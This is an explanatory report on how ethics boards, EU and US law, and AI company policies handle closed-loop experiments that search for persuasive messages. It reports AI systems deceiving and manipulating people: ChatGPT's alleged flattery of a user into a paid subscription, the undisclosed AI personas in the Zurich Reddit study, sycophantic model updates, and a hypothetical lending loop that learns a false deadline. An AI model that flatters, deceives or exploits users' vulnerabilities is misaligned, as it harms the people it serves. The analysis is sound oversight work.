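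Once a study has approval, researchers must get any change approved before making it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger to participants. A single experienced reviewer can approve minor changes. The ethics board reviews studies that needed a full meeting again at least once a year, but it usually does not do this for low-risk studies approved through the faster procedure. A low-risk closed-loop experiment could therefore run for years without a scheduled second review, although researchers would still have to report unexpected problems.

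According to the eCFR text, review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board can reject an experiment because its messages would distress participants, but it is not supposed to reject one because a company might later use the most effective message on millions of other people.

There are good reasons for this limit. Board members have no special ability to predict how others will use a finding, and with a broader remit they could block research because they disliked its political implications. But when a loop searches for ways to influence people, most of the potential harm would come after the experiment has ended.

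### Who has to follow the rules

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Many universities choose to apply the same standards to all their research on people. A company that pays for its own experiments usually does not have to follow the rule.

The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". By this definition, a psychologist who compares two checkout pages to test a theory of choice is doing research, while a shop that runs the same comparison to increase its own sales probably is not.

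A human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's environment counts as an intervention, so altering a web page can qualify. Building a digital twin from a named person's private records could also bring that person under the rule. If the researcher cannot readily tell whose records they are, the rule generally does not apply.

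State law can reach further than the federal rules. Maryland applies those rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, so a company there cannot avoid review simply by using its own money. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop research that violates the rules. A company can still argue that an A/B test is not research, because Maryland relies on the federal rules for that definition.

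Ethics rules in other countries also have gaps. Australian institutions that receive money from the country's main medical research funder must follow its National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research, but the statement does not bind every private company. Companies can still seek review voluntarily, as Explore Science did when it got approval from Bellberry, a nonprofit that runs ethics boards for other organizations. In Switzerland, the Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the body. Most experiments on persuasion fall outside it, so Swiss universities rely on their own committees to review them.

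### The exemption for harmless experiments

Behavioral experiments can be exempt from most of the Common Rule if they use "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. The researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Researchers can record only spoken or written responses, typed data, or audio and video, and they must meet further conditions on privacy.

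An advisory committee to the US health department explained how to apply these conditions in guidance published by HHS (2017). It interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Its examples include the following:

| Experiment | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students browse a social network or a news site, then attempt an unsolvable puzzle | Yes | Anonymous, with no appreciable risk |
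| Restaurant customers do or do not see a suggested tip, having agreed that researchers would hide some details | Yes | Harmless, and they accepted the deception in advance |
| Nursing home patients hear music in their rooms every night for two weeks | No | Harmless but not brief |
| Students use a simulated dating app that always ends in rejection | No | Likely to cause shame or humiliation |
| Researchers change the timing of a walk signal and film pedestrians without asking them | No | No agreement in advance |

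The tasks in AutoCog and Auto-Psych resemble the exempt examples, since they take minutes and involve fictional products or coin flips. A short political debate with a chatbot might also qualify if participants know that they are in a study. The exemption is a worse fit for experiments that search for ways to influence people. A loop rewarded for lasting changes in behavior could find messages that cause lasting harm, which the exemption rules out. The condition about offense also assumes that the researcher knows what participants will see, but a researcher could meet it simply because the messages have not been written yet.

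More experiments may soon be exempt, because HHS has said it is considering changes to the Common Rule, including broader exemptions, to reduce the burden on researchers and review boards. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. Gill (2026) criticized the plan in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* in September, when the department had not yet published a text. Gill quotes the department's aim to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities" and fears that vulnerable people will lose protection. Concentrating on risky studies could give boards more time to examine experiments that search for ways to influence people, but only if those experiments count as high-risk.

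### Approving stimuli that do not exist yet

An ethics board normally reads the questions or messages that participants will see. In a closed loop, many of these do not exist yet when the board approves the study. Submitting each new one as an amendment would make the loop much slower.

Researchers can get a single approval, called an umbrella protocol, for a whole series of similar experiments instead of seeking approval for each one. Prystawski and colleagues ran all of Auto-Psych's experiments with new participants under one Stanford protocol. The fixed templates and consent text made the format of each experiment predictable.

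AutoCog's ethics arrangements were similar. Jagadish and colleagues report that it ran under a Princeton University protocol with the broad title "Towards a unified understanding and reliable estimation of cognitive processes". Participants were aged 18 to 55. A consent screen told them that the study concerned performance in simple computerized tasks, that they might feel mildly tired or bored, and that they could leave at any time. It also explained how the researchers would handle their data. The paper's description of this screen does not mention telling people that AI had designed the experiment.

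AutoCog's software also rejected any design outside fixed limits. For instance, no participant could face more than 100 choices, and every expert's stated accuracy had to be between 50% and 100%. The researchers set these limits mainly for scientific reasons, but the limits also kept the experiments predictable enough for a board to assess in advance.

If four experts each rate a product 0 or 1, there are 16 possible sets of ratings and 120 pairs of different sets, few enough for a reviewer to read them all. If the ratings run from 0 to 5, there are 1,296 sets and 839,160 pairs. No reviewer would read that many, but it isn't necessary, because every pair is the same kind of small table of numbers about imaginary products.

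A program that writes messages by filling each of 50 positions with one of 1,000 words can produce 10¹⁵⁰ sequences. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones could include both an honest appeal and a threat, so approving one message gives a review board little information about the next. An umbrella protocol for a loop that generates messages would have to cover the search procedure as well as the message format. The board might ask what the objective is, which topics are off limits, who reads new messages and what would stop the experiment. The Common Rule provides some basis for these questions because it requires researchers to monitor incoming data for participants' safety when appropriate.

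Clinical researchers face a similar problem in platform trials, which test several treatments and can add new ones over time. A board can approve the rule for moving patients between treatments without reviewing each assignment, but researchers normally submit an amendment before adding a drug. A loop that generates its own messages is closer to a trial with a newly invented drug in each round.

Explore Science took a more restrictive approach. Wehr and colleagues launched the study by hand and limited the system to tasks and a questionnaire that already had ethics approval. But the later projects reused the first one's data, so participants' consent had to cover purposes that the system had not yet specified. Researchers often reuse data this way, and the recruitment platforms had removed the participants' identities, but an ethics board could not have judged every purpose in advance.

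Automation also raises the question of who answers to the review board when something goes wrong. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI agents cannot be morally responsible for research, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer for the results. Pennock leaves how to monitor and audit agents in detail to future research.

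### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment before posting it.

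A university ethics committee reviewed the Reddit study in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not legally binding.

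The forum's moderators later reported that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, but that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. To personalize the arguments, a second language model estimated a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their past posts, and the first model used this profile to write its reply.

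On this forum, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In the researchers' unpublished draft, personalized replies earned a delta from about 18% of the people they addressed, compared with about 17% for replies without personalization and about 9% for replies from a version trained on successful comments from the forum. The draft put the rate for ordinary users at about 3%, but the comparison with them was not randomized, because they chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The small gap between personalized and non-personalized replies suggests that adding personalization without review made the experiment considerably more intrusive for little or no extra persuasion.

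The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would adopt a stricter process that included consulting online communities in advance.

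The committee identified two of the main problems, deception and rule-breaking, months before the first comment appeared. It failed to prevent them because the researchers did not have to follow its advice or get its approval to change the method. The Common Rule would have required approval for the change, but a US board could still have waived consent if it judged the risk minimal.

Checking each comment for harmful content did not prevent the harm either, because the false identities were part of the researchers' design. A closed loop with the same kind of human check could have the same weakness.

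### Dual-use research policy

Biologists have a separate review for knowledge that others could misuse. Under US policies introduced in 2012 and 2014, researchers had to check whether federally funded work involved any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and could produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease harder to treat. If it did, a committee at their institution decided whether it was dual-use research of concern and, if so, drew up a plan to reduce the risk. Unlike an ethics board, this committee had to consider what might happen after the research ended.

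The policy defines such research as life sciences work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, national security or certain other interests. Because it is limited to the life sciences, the definition does not cover psychology experiments, though the rest of its wording could cover a powerful new method of mass manipulation. A 2024 replacement extended the list of agents and encouraged institutions to oversee computer models, but only those that could help someone design dangerous biological agents.

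The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for a strategy on dangerous biological research done without federal funding. Research without federal funding is one of the main gaps in the Common Rule, but the strategy would address that gap only for biology.

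Germany has a broader system. In 2014, the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for security-relevant research in every discipline. A psychologist could ask one about a study of manipulation. The committees mostly advise researchers, so they depend on someone recognizing the risk and asking for help.

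*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a stronger incentive that Stanford has tested. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to explain how their work might harm society and how they would reduce that harm. A panel could ask for changes, and the university released the money only after the process was complete. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced their project's design. This shows that a university can review the long-range effects that its ethics board must set aside. However, the review takes place before the research begins, so the panel would still have to assess a search without knowing what the search would find.

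### Facebook's emotion experiment

Companies can run very large experiments without any of these reviews. In an experiment involving 689,003 people, Facebook changed users' news feeds for one week in January 2012 to see whether emotions spread between friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in June 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

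Software classified friends' posts as positive or negative by looking for emotional words. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever they loaded their feed. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. The effects were tiny, and the words people post are an imperfect measure of how they feel. The experiment was not a closed loop, because users' responses did not affect what the software tested next.

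Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two researchers had been at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment and the university's researchers had seen only the results. The paper nevertheless credits all three with designing the research. It describes users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the company did not add research to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment.

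After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that the experiment may not have met the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Maryland's law did apply, and asked the state's attorney general to act. Facebook introduced an internal review process in October 2014, with closer scrutiny for research on sensitive subjects or particular groups of people.

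#### Should companies have review boards?

The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed such boards a year before the controversy, in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). He pointed out that academics need permission to study a few people, while companies do not, even though they have far more data and a financial motive to exploit people's weaknesses. Each board would be a small group of employees from different backgrounds who would apply agreed principles to studies of consumers. In 2015, the Obama administration included a similar idea in a draft privacy bill, which never became law.

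An internal board could examine a loop's objective and its data, which outsiders seldom see. But its members would depend on the company for their jobs, so they might hesitate to stop a profitable test. Calo presented the proposal as a thought experiment and did not claim it would solve every problem.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has questioned whether experiments deserve more suspicion than the ordinary decisions companies make. Facebook already used software to choose which posts people saw, and nobody had shown that the usual selection was better for them than the experimental one. Meyer calls it an "A/B illusion" to see a test as risky but accept an untested policy imposed on everyone. She and other ethicists warned in *Nature* in 2014 that harsh criticism of Facebook would encourage companies to keep their research secret.

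Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested how people judge randomized experiments that compare two policies in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Across 16 studies, 5,873 people rated policies in areas such as health care and poverty relief. In one scenario, a hospital director could remind doctors of safety steps by printing them on their badges or on posters. People generally found either policy acceptable for everyone. They were much more likely to object when the director assigned patients to the two policies at random to find out which saved more lives.

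Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can make people look more hostile to experiments than they are. Suppose half of people rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the opposite. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone gives the test the same rating as the policy they like less, the test averages 2, even though nobody objects to testing itself. Heck, Meyer and colleagues then asked each participant to rate both policies and the test. Some still rated the test lower than either policy, so this explanation does not account for all the opposition.

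Meyer's argument is strongest when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone. Testing both then exposes nobody to anything worse and may show which is better. In a loop that writes its own messages, people may see a new version before anyone has judged whether it is acceptable.

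## Law and company policy on manipulation

A company that doesn't need an ethics board's approval to run a test can still break the law by using the message the test selects. Consumer protection law and the European Union's AI Act apply to products whether or not the testing is called research. AI companies have also adopted their own policies on manipulation, some of which are voluntary.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

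The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a short list of AI practices, two of which concern manipulation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines that break the article into conditions. As the law firm summary Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

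1. **Technique.** The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. **Distortion.** The objective or the effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. **A different decision.** People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

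Suppose a lender runs a closed loop in which a language model writes loan offers and a bandit algorithm chooses among them to maximize the number of loans people accept. After a few weeks, the loop settles on an offer with a false deadline, which nobody at the company asked for or noticed. Of the people who see an honest offer, 8% accept, compared with 12% of those who see the false deadline.

The false deadline is a deceptive technique, so the loop meets the first condition. An unintended effect can be enough to meet the second. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behavior, and that lawmakers widened it.

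The lender's records would help prove the third condition. Because the bandit assigned the offers partly at random, a regulator could estimate that the false deadline led about four more people in every 100 to borrow. But the regulator could not tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the offer impaired anyone's judgment, so someone would have to read the offer.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to check, because the loop records who accepts a loan, not what happens to them afterwards. The lender's repayment data might show that many of the extra borrowers fell into debt. The same false deadline would probably not violate Article 5 if the company sold T-shirts, however many people it deceived, because buying a T-shirt is unlikely to cause significant harm.

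#### Does anyone have to intend the harm?

Lawyers disagree about what intent the guidelines require. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a purposefully manipulative technique is illegal only if the system's provider or the company using it intends to cause significant harm. According to DLA Piper (2025), no human has to intend deception, as long as the system itself uses such techniques.

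The second reading fits the Act better. Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, states that a company can break the ban without intending significant harm, as long as the manipulation causes it. The recital also suggests that companies may escape blame for distortions caused by unforeseeable factors outside the system and beyond their control. The lender could hardly use that defense, because its own system produced the false deadline, and researchers have warned for years that optimizing for clicks or sales can lead to manipulation.

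A company might still dispute the word "purposefully" by claiming that a guilt trip its loop discovered was not purposeful, because a bandit algorithm only optimizes a number. The claim would be weaker for a false deadline, which the ban on deceptive techniques may cover by itself. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will have to settle the question.

#### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies whether or not the system deceives anyone, but only if it distorts people's behavior, by design or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

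Suppose the lender's loop learns that people with overdue bills are most likely to accept a very expensive loan on the day their rent is due. The offer may be entirely true, but the system is still exploiting their economic situation. It could do this without labeling anyone as poor, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment identified gullible users from cues in their backgrounds. A regulator might notice the pattern only by comparing the offers made to different groups.

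It is less clear whether loneliness counts as a social situation. If it does not, this part of the ban could leave many users of companion apps unprotected.

#### The research exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. AutoCog and Auto-Psych would probably be exempt. The Act also excludes testing before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

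A company could therefore use simulated customers to search for a manipulative message without violating Article 5. The ban could apply once the company tried the message on real customers. A university experiment might still be exempt at that stage, but the university's ethics board would normally have to approve it.

### European rules on deceptive interfaces

Other EU laws restrict manipulation even when it does not cause significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

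The Commission has enforced this ban. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for a blue checkmark that seemed to show X had verified who they were.

The DSA would not cover the lender, because a company that sells its own loans online is not a platform. The DSA also excludes practices that fall under the EU's privacy law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive applies to all traders, and it lists falsely claiming that an offer lasts only a very limited time among the practices that are always unfair. The lender's deadline is therefore already illegal, whether or not borrowers suffer significant harm.

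#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes changes that would affect closed loops. Article 10 would extend a ban like the DSA's to every trader with an online interface. The ban would cover designs *likely* to deceive or manipulate consumers, so authorities would not need proof that anyone had been misled. The Commission could also add newly discovered designs to a blacklist without new legislation.

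The proposal is weaker on personalization. It would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, and profiling-based advertising to anyone the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. A ban on harmful personalized pricing would also protect vulnerable adults, but only if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that they were vulnerable. A company whose contextual bandit learned to charge struggling customers more might never know they were vulnerable, and it would not have to collect extra data to find out.

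The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising leaves it out. The proposal's general test of vulnerability would still cover misfortunes serious enough to impair someone's judgment. That could protect a grieving person whom the AI Act's list might not cover.

The EU has proposed rules that would let consumers turn off addictive features that encourage excessive spending, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The Commission now only coordinates large consumer cases between national authorities. Under the proposed rules, it could investigate some of them itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

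### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on AI manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a broad law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test requires intent, and a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury.

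The FTC has already used A/B tests as evidence. In 2022 it accused Credit Karma, a personal finance company, of telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and loans when they were not. Almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The company's tests had shown that people were more likely to click on "pre-approved" than on a claim that their odds were excellent, so a bandit algorithm rewarded for clicks would also have selected that wording. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

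In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The same year, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

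#### State laws on interfaces and companion chatbots

States have added narrower rules. California's privacy law, for example, invalidates consent obtained through a dark pattern, an interface that substantially impairs people's choices. The state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in 2025, partly because Honda's website made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. These rules protect decisions about personal data, so they would not stop a company from using a closed-loop experiment to find a deceptive way to sell cars.

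New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users known to be minors and lets people sue if a violation harms them.

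An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Lawmakers removed that section, which was the part closest to regulating what a chatbot maximizes. A company can give every required warning and still train its chatbot to prolong conversations.

#### The DETOUR Act

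The DETOUR Act, a proposed federal law, would have regulated the experiments themselves. Senator Mark Warner introduced versions of it in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The last version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. Before dividing users into groups for certain behavioral experiments, a company would have needed each person's explicit consent, and accepting the general terms of service would not have counted. It would also have needed a review board with the power to reject experiments. Every 90 days, the company would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research and publicly disclose experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

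The 2023 bill's requirements covered only experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. They would probably have applied to Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, but they would not have applied to the lender's loop, even if frightening people turned out to work best, because its designers only wanted to sell loans.

An earlier version of the DETOUR Act required consent for "behavioral or psychological experiments or studies" in general. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* criticized that version as a massive extension of the FTC's authority. The earlier version might have required consent for many ordinary A/B tests, including harmless ones. A rule based on a loop's objective and design space would be easier to aim at risky searches than either version.

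### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and in 2026 they began using them in cases about chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency.

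The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to draw people into ever longer conversations, which gave the company training data and helped it sell more expensive subscriptions. For example, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, so he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher later examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

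No court has ruled on these allegations. The figures show that ChatGPT was sycophantic with Brooks, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to be. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its withdrawn GPT-4o update to an unintended combination of training changes. That explanation might weaken the claim of purposeful design, but a consumer protection case can succeed without proof of intent.

Responding to the October suits, OpenAI pointed to its protections for children and its reminders to take breaks. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports the company's figure that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Some teenagers could still be heavy users. If 2% spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

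The states have won concessions from a technology company before. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended nearly every state's claims over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. The settlement also required stronger safety measures, but it came only after teenagers had used the platforms widely for years.

### What AI companies test for

AI companies choose which dangers to look for before they release a model, though EU law has begun to limit that choice. Google DeepMind is the main company whose safety framework treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The current version of the framework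 dates from April 2026.

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation with human participants, as in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to an AI model or to a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain the experiment. They also count the model's manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the capability level for manipulation exploratory.

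Like most experiments on AI persuasion, these tests use a fixed model, so they could underestimate what it might do in a closed loop. A better test would also try to optimize the model, though doing so might itself produce a dangerous system.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google has also strengthened security for its most dangerous capabilities, apparently including manipulation. This security makes a model harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to write advertisements.

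#### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness before release. In one test, people compared the models' arguments with real replies from r/changemyview, the forum where the University of Zurich ran its experiment. OpenAI placed several models between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual influence on large numbers of people fits these criteria poorly, though it could still cause serious harm.

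OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures are better suited to propaganda than to a shop whose closed-loop sales system gradually starts deceiving customers, because the shop is not campaigning for anything and may not know which tactics the system has found.

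#### Anthropic's rules for its models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has likewise focused on dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and has no threshold for persuasion. The company deals with manipulation mainly through its usage policy and the constitution it uses to train Claude. The usage policy bars deceptive political activity and voter targeting.

Under Claude's constitution, which Anthropic revised in January 2026, Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or encourage excessive engagement. These limits apply to Claude's own attempts to influence people. When someone asks for help influencing others, Claude is supposed to weigh the likely harms and benefits. It might help a psychologist study manipulation but refuse to help someone manipulate a particular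 person.

A closed loop can make that judgment difficult. A request for 20 versions of a loan offer looks harmless, and the model may never receive information about which version the bandit algorithm selected or why it worked.

#### The EU's rules for powerful models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice for meeting these duties lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

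These duties generally apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They would not cover the developers of most small models, including models like the Llama model that became so persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' UK study.

### Who can see the evidence

Most of these rules depend on records that only the company has, such as the loop's objective, the messages it tried and who received them.

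| Rule | What triggers it | Who can obtain evidence | When it can act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | National regulators | Once the system is on the market or in use, even before harm | In force, with no widely known fine for manipulation |
| AI Act, powerful models | Releasing such a model in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | Before and after release | In force, with the Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
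| DSA, Article 25 | A platform interface that deceives or manipulates | The Commission and national regulators | Once the interface is in use | Enforced against X |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any trader's interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate | The Commission and national authorities | Once the interface is in use | Proposed |
| FTC Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | The FTC | Usually after people complain | Enforced against Credit Karma and Amazon |
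| State consumer protection laws | Similar to the FTC Act | State attorneys general | Usually after harm | Meta settled, OpenAI cases pending |
| Companion chatbot laws | Offering a companion chatbot | State officials, or users who sue | Before harm, through required precautions | In force in New York and California |
| DETOUR Act | An experiment designed to alter emotions | The company's review board | Before the experiment | Never became law |
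| Google DeepMind's framework | A model's ability to manipulate | Google and any testers it chooses | Before release | Voluntary |

Outsiders often start with very little of this information. Florida's complaint relies heavily on news reports, public statements and conversations that users shared. One of its main statistics comes from a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is weak evidence of manipulation, since many users may have asked questions whose correct answer was yes. Records of what OpenAI rewarded during training would be much better evidence.

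The states have begun to ask for such records. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), the features under scrutiny included ChatGPT's agreeable tone, its memory of past conversations and its ways of keeping people engaged. State attorneys general separately sent a letter about sycophancy to 13 companies, including Chai, whose reward models had predicted whether users would keep talking.

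The company frameworks give outsiders less access. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google publishes safety reports, such as the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, and allows some independent testing. But those reports assess Google's models, and the evidence about a customer's closed loop would be in the customer's own records.

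Even a regulator with full legal powers can obtain only records that exist. To reconstruct the lender's search, it would need every version of the offer, including those the loop dropped, and the bandit algorithm's records of who was assigned each version. A lender that kept only the winning offer and the total number of loans could not show how its loop arrived at a false deadline or whom it targeted during the search.

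## Whether the search can outrun review

A search outruns review when a harmful message reaches people before anyone with the power to stop it notices the problem. Whether that happens depends on how long it takes to test a message, to review one, and for harm to become visible.

### How long testing and review take

Online tests can be quick. Prolific tells AI developers that its studies "launch in minutes and return responses in hours". Each participant in AutoCog's experiments needed six to eight minutes.

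Ethics review takes days to months. The table shows median times in calendar days for new studies. The figures come from the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025), and Feldman, Devine and Merrill's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), which covers Boston University's medical campus. The last row is an accreditation body's benchmark, reported in Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025).

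| Ethics board | Full meeting | Faster procedure | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, health and behavioral sciences | 55 | 33 | 10.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 60 | 36 | – |
| Boston University, medical campus | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Accreditation benchmark | 42 | 18 | 10 |

Few studies need a meeting of the full review board. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, reports that 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% went through the faster procedure and 3% went to the full board. Researchers running a harmless online experiment will therefore often get a decision in a week or two.

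Review boards can also speed up. According to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*, Dutch committees took a median of 98 days to judge ordinary medical research in 2019, including 50 days when the application was with the committee. For 28 COVID-19 studies in 2020, the total fell to 10.5 days, but those studies had priority, which a committee cannot give to every study.

Review delays matter most when a study keeps changing. At Mount Sinai, the median amendment took 6 days through the faster procedure and 42 days at a full meeting. If AutoCog had needed a six-day amendment before each of its five cycles, the amendments would have added 30 days. An umbrella protocol avoids this delay, but reviewers then don't look at the study again as it changes.

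### How long harm takes to become visible

Most company tests never go to an ethics board, so there the important delay is the time until somebody notices the harm. It varies enormously:

- **Days.** OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after the rollout finished.
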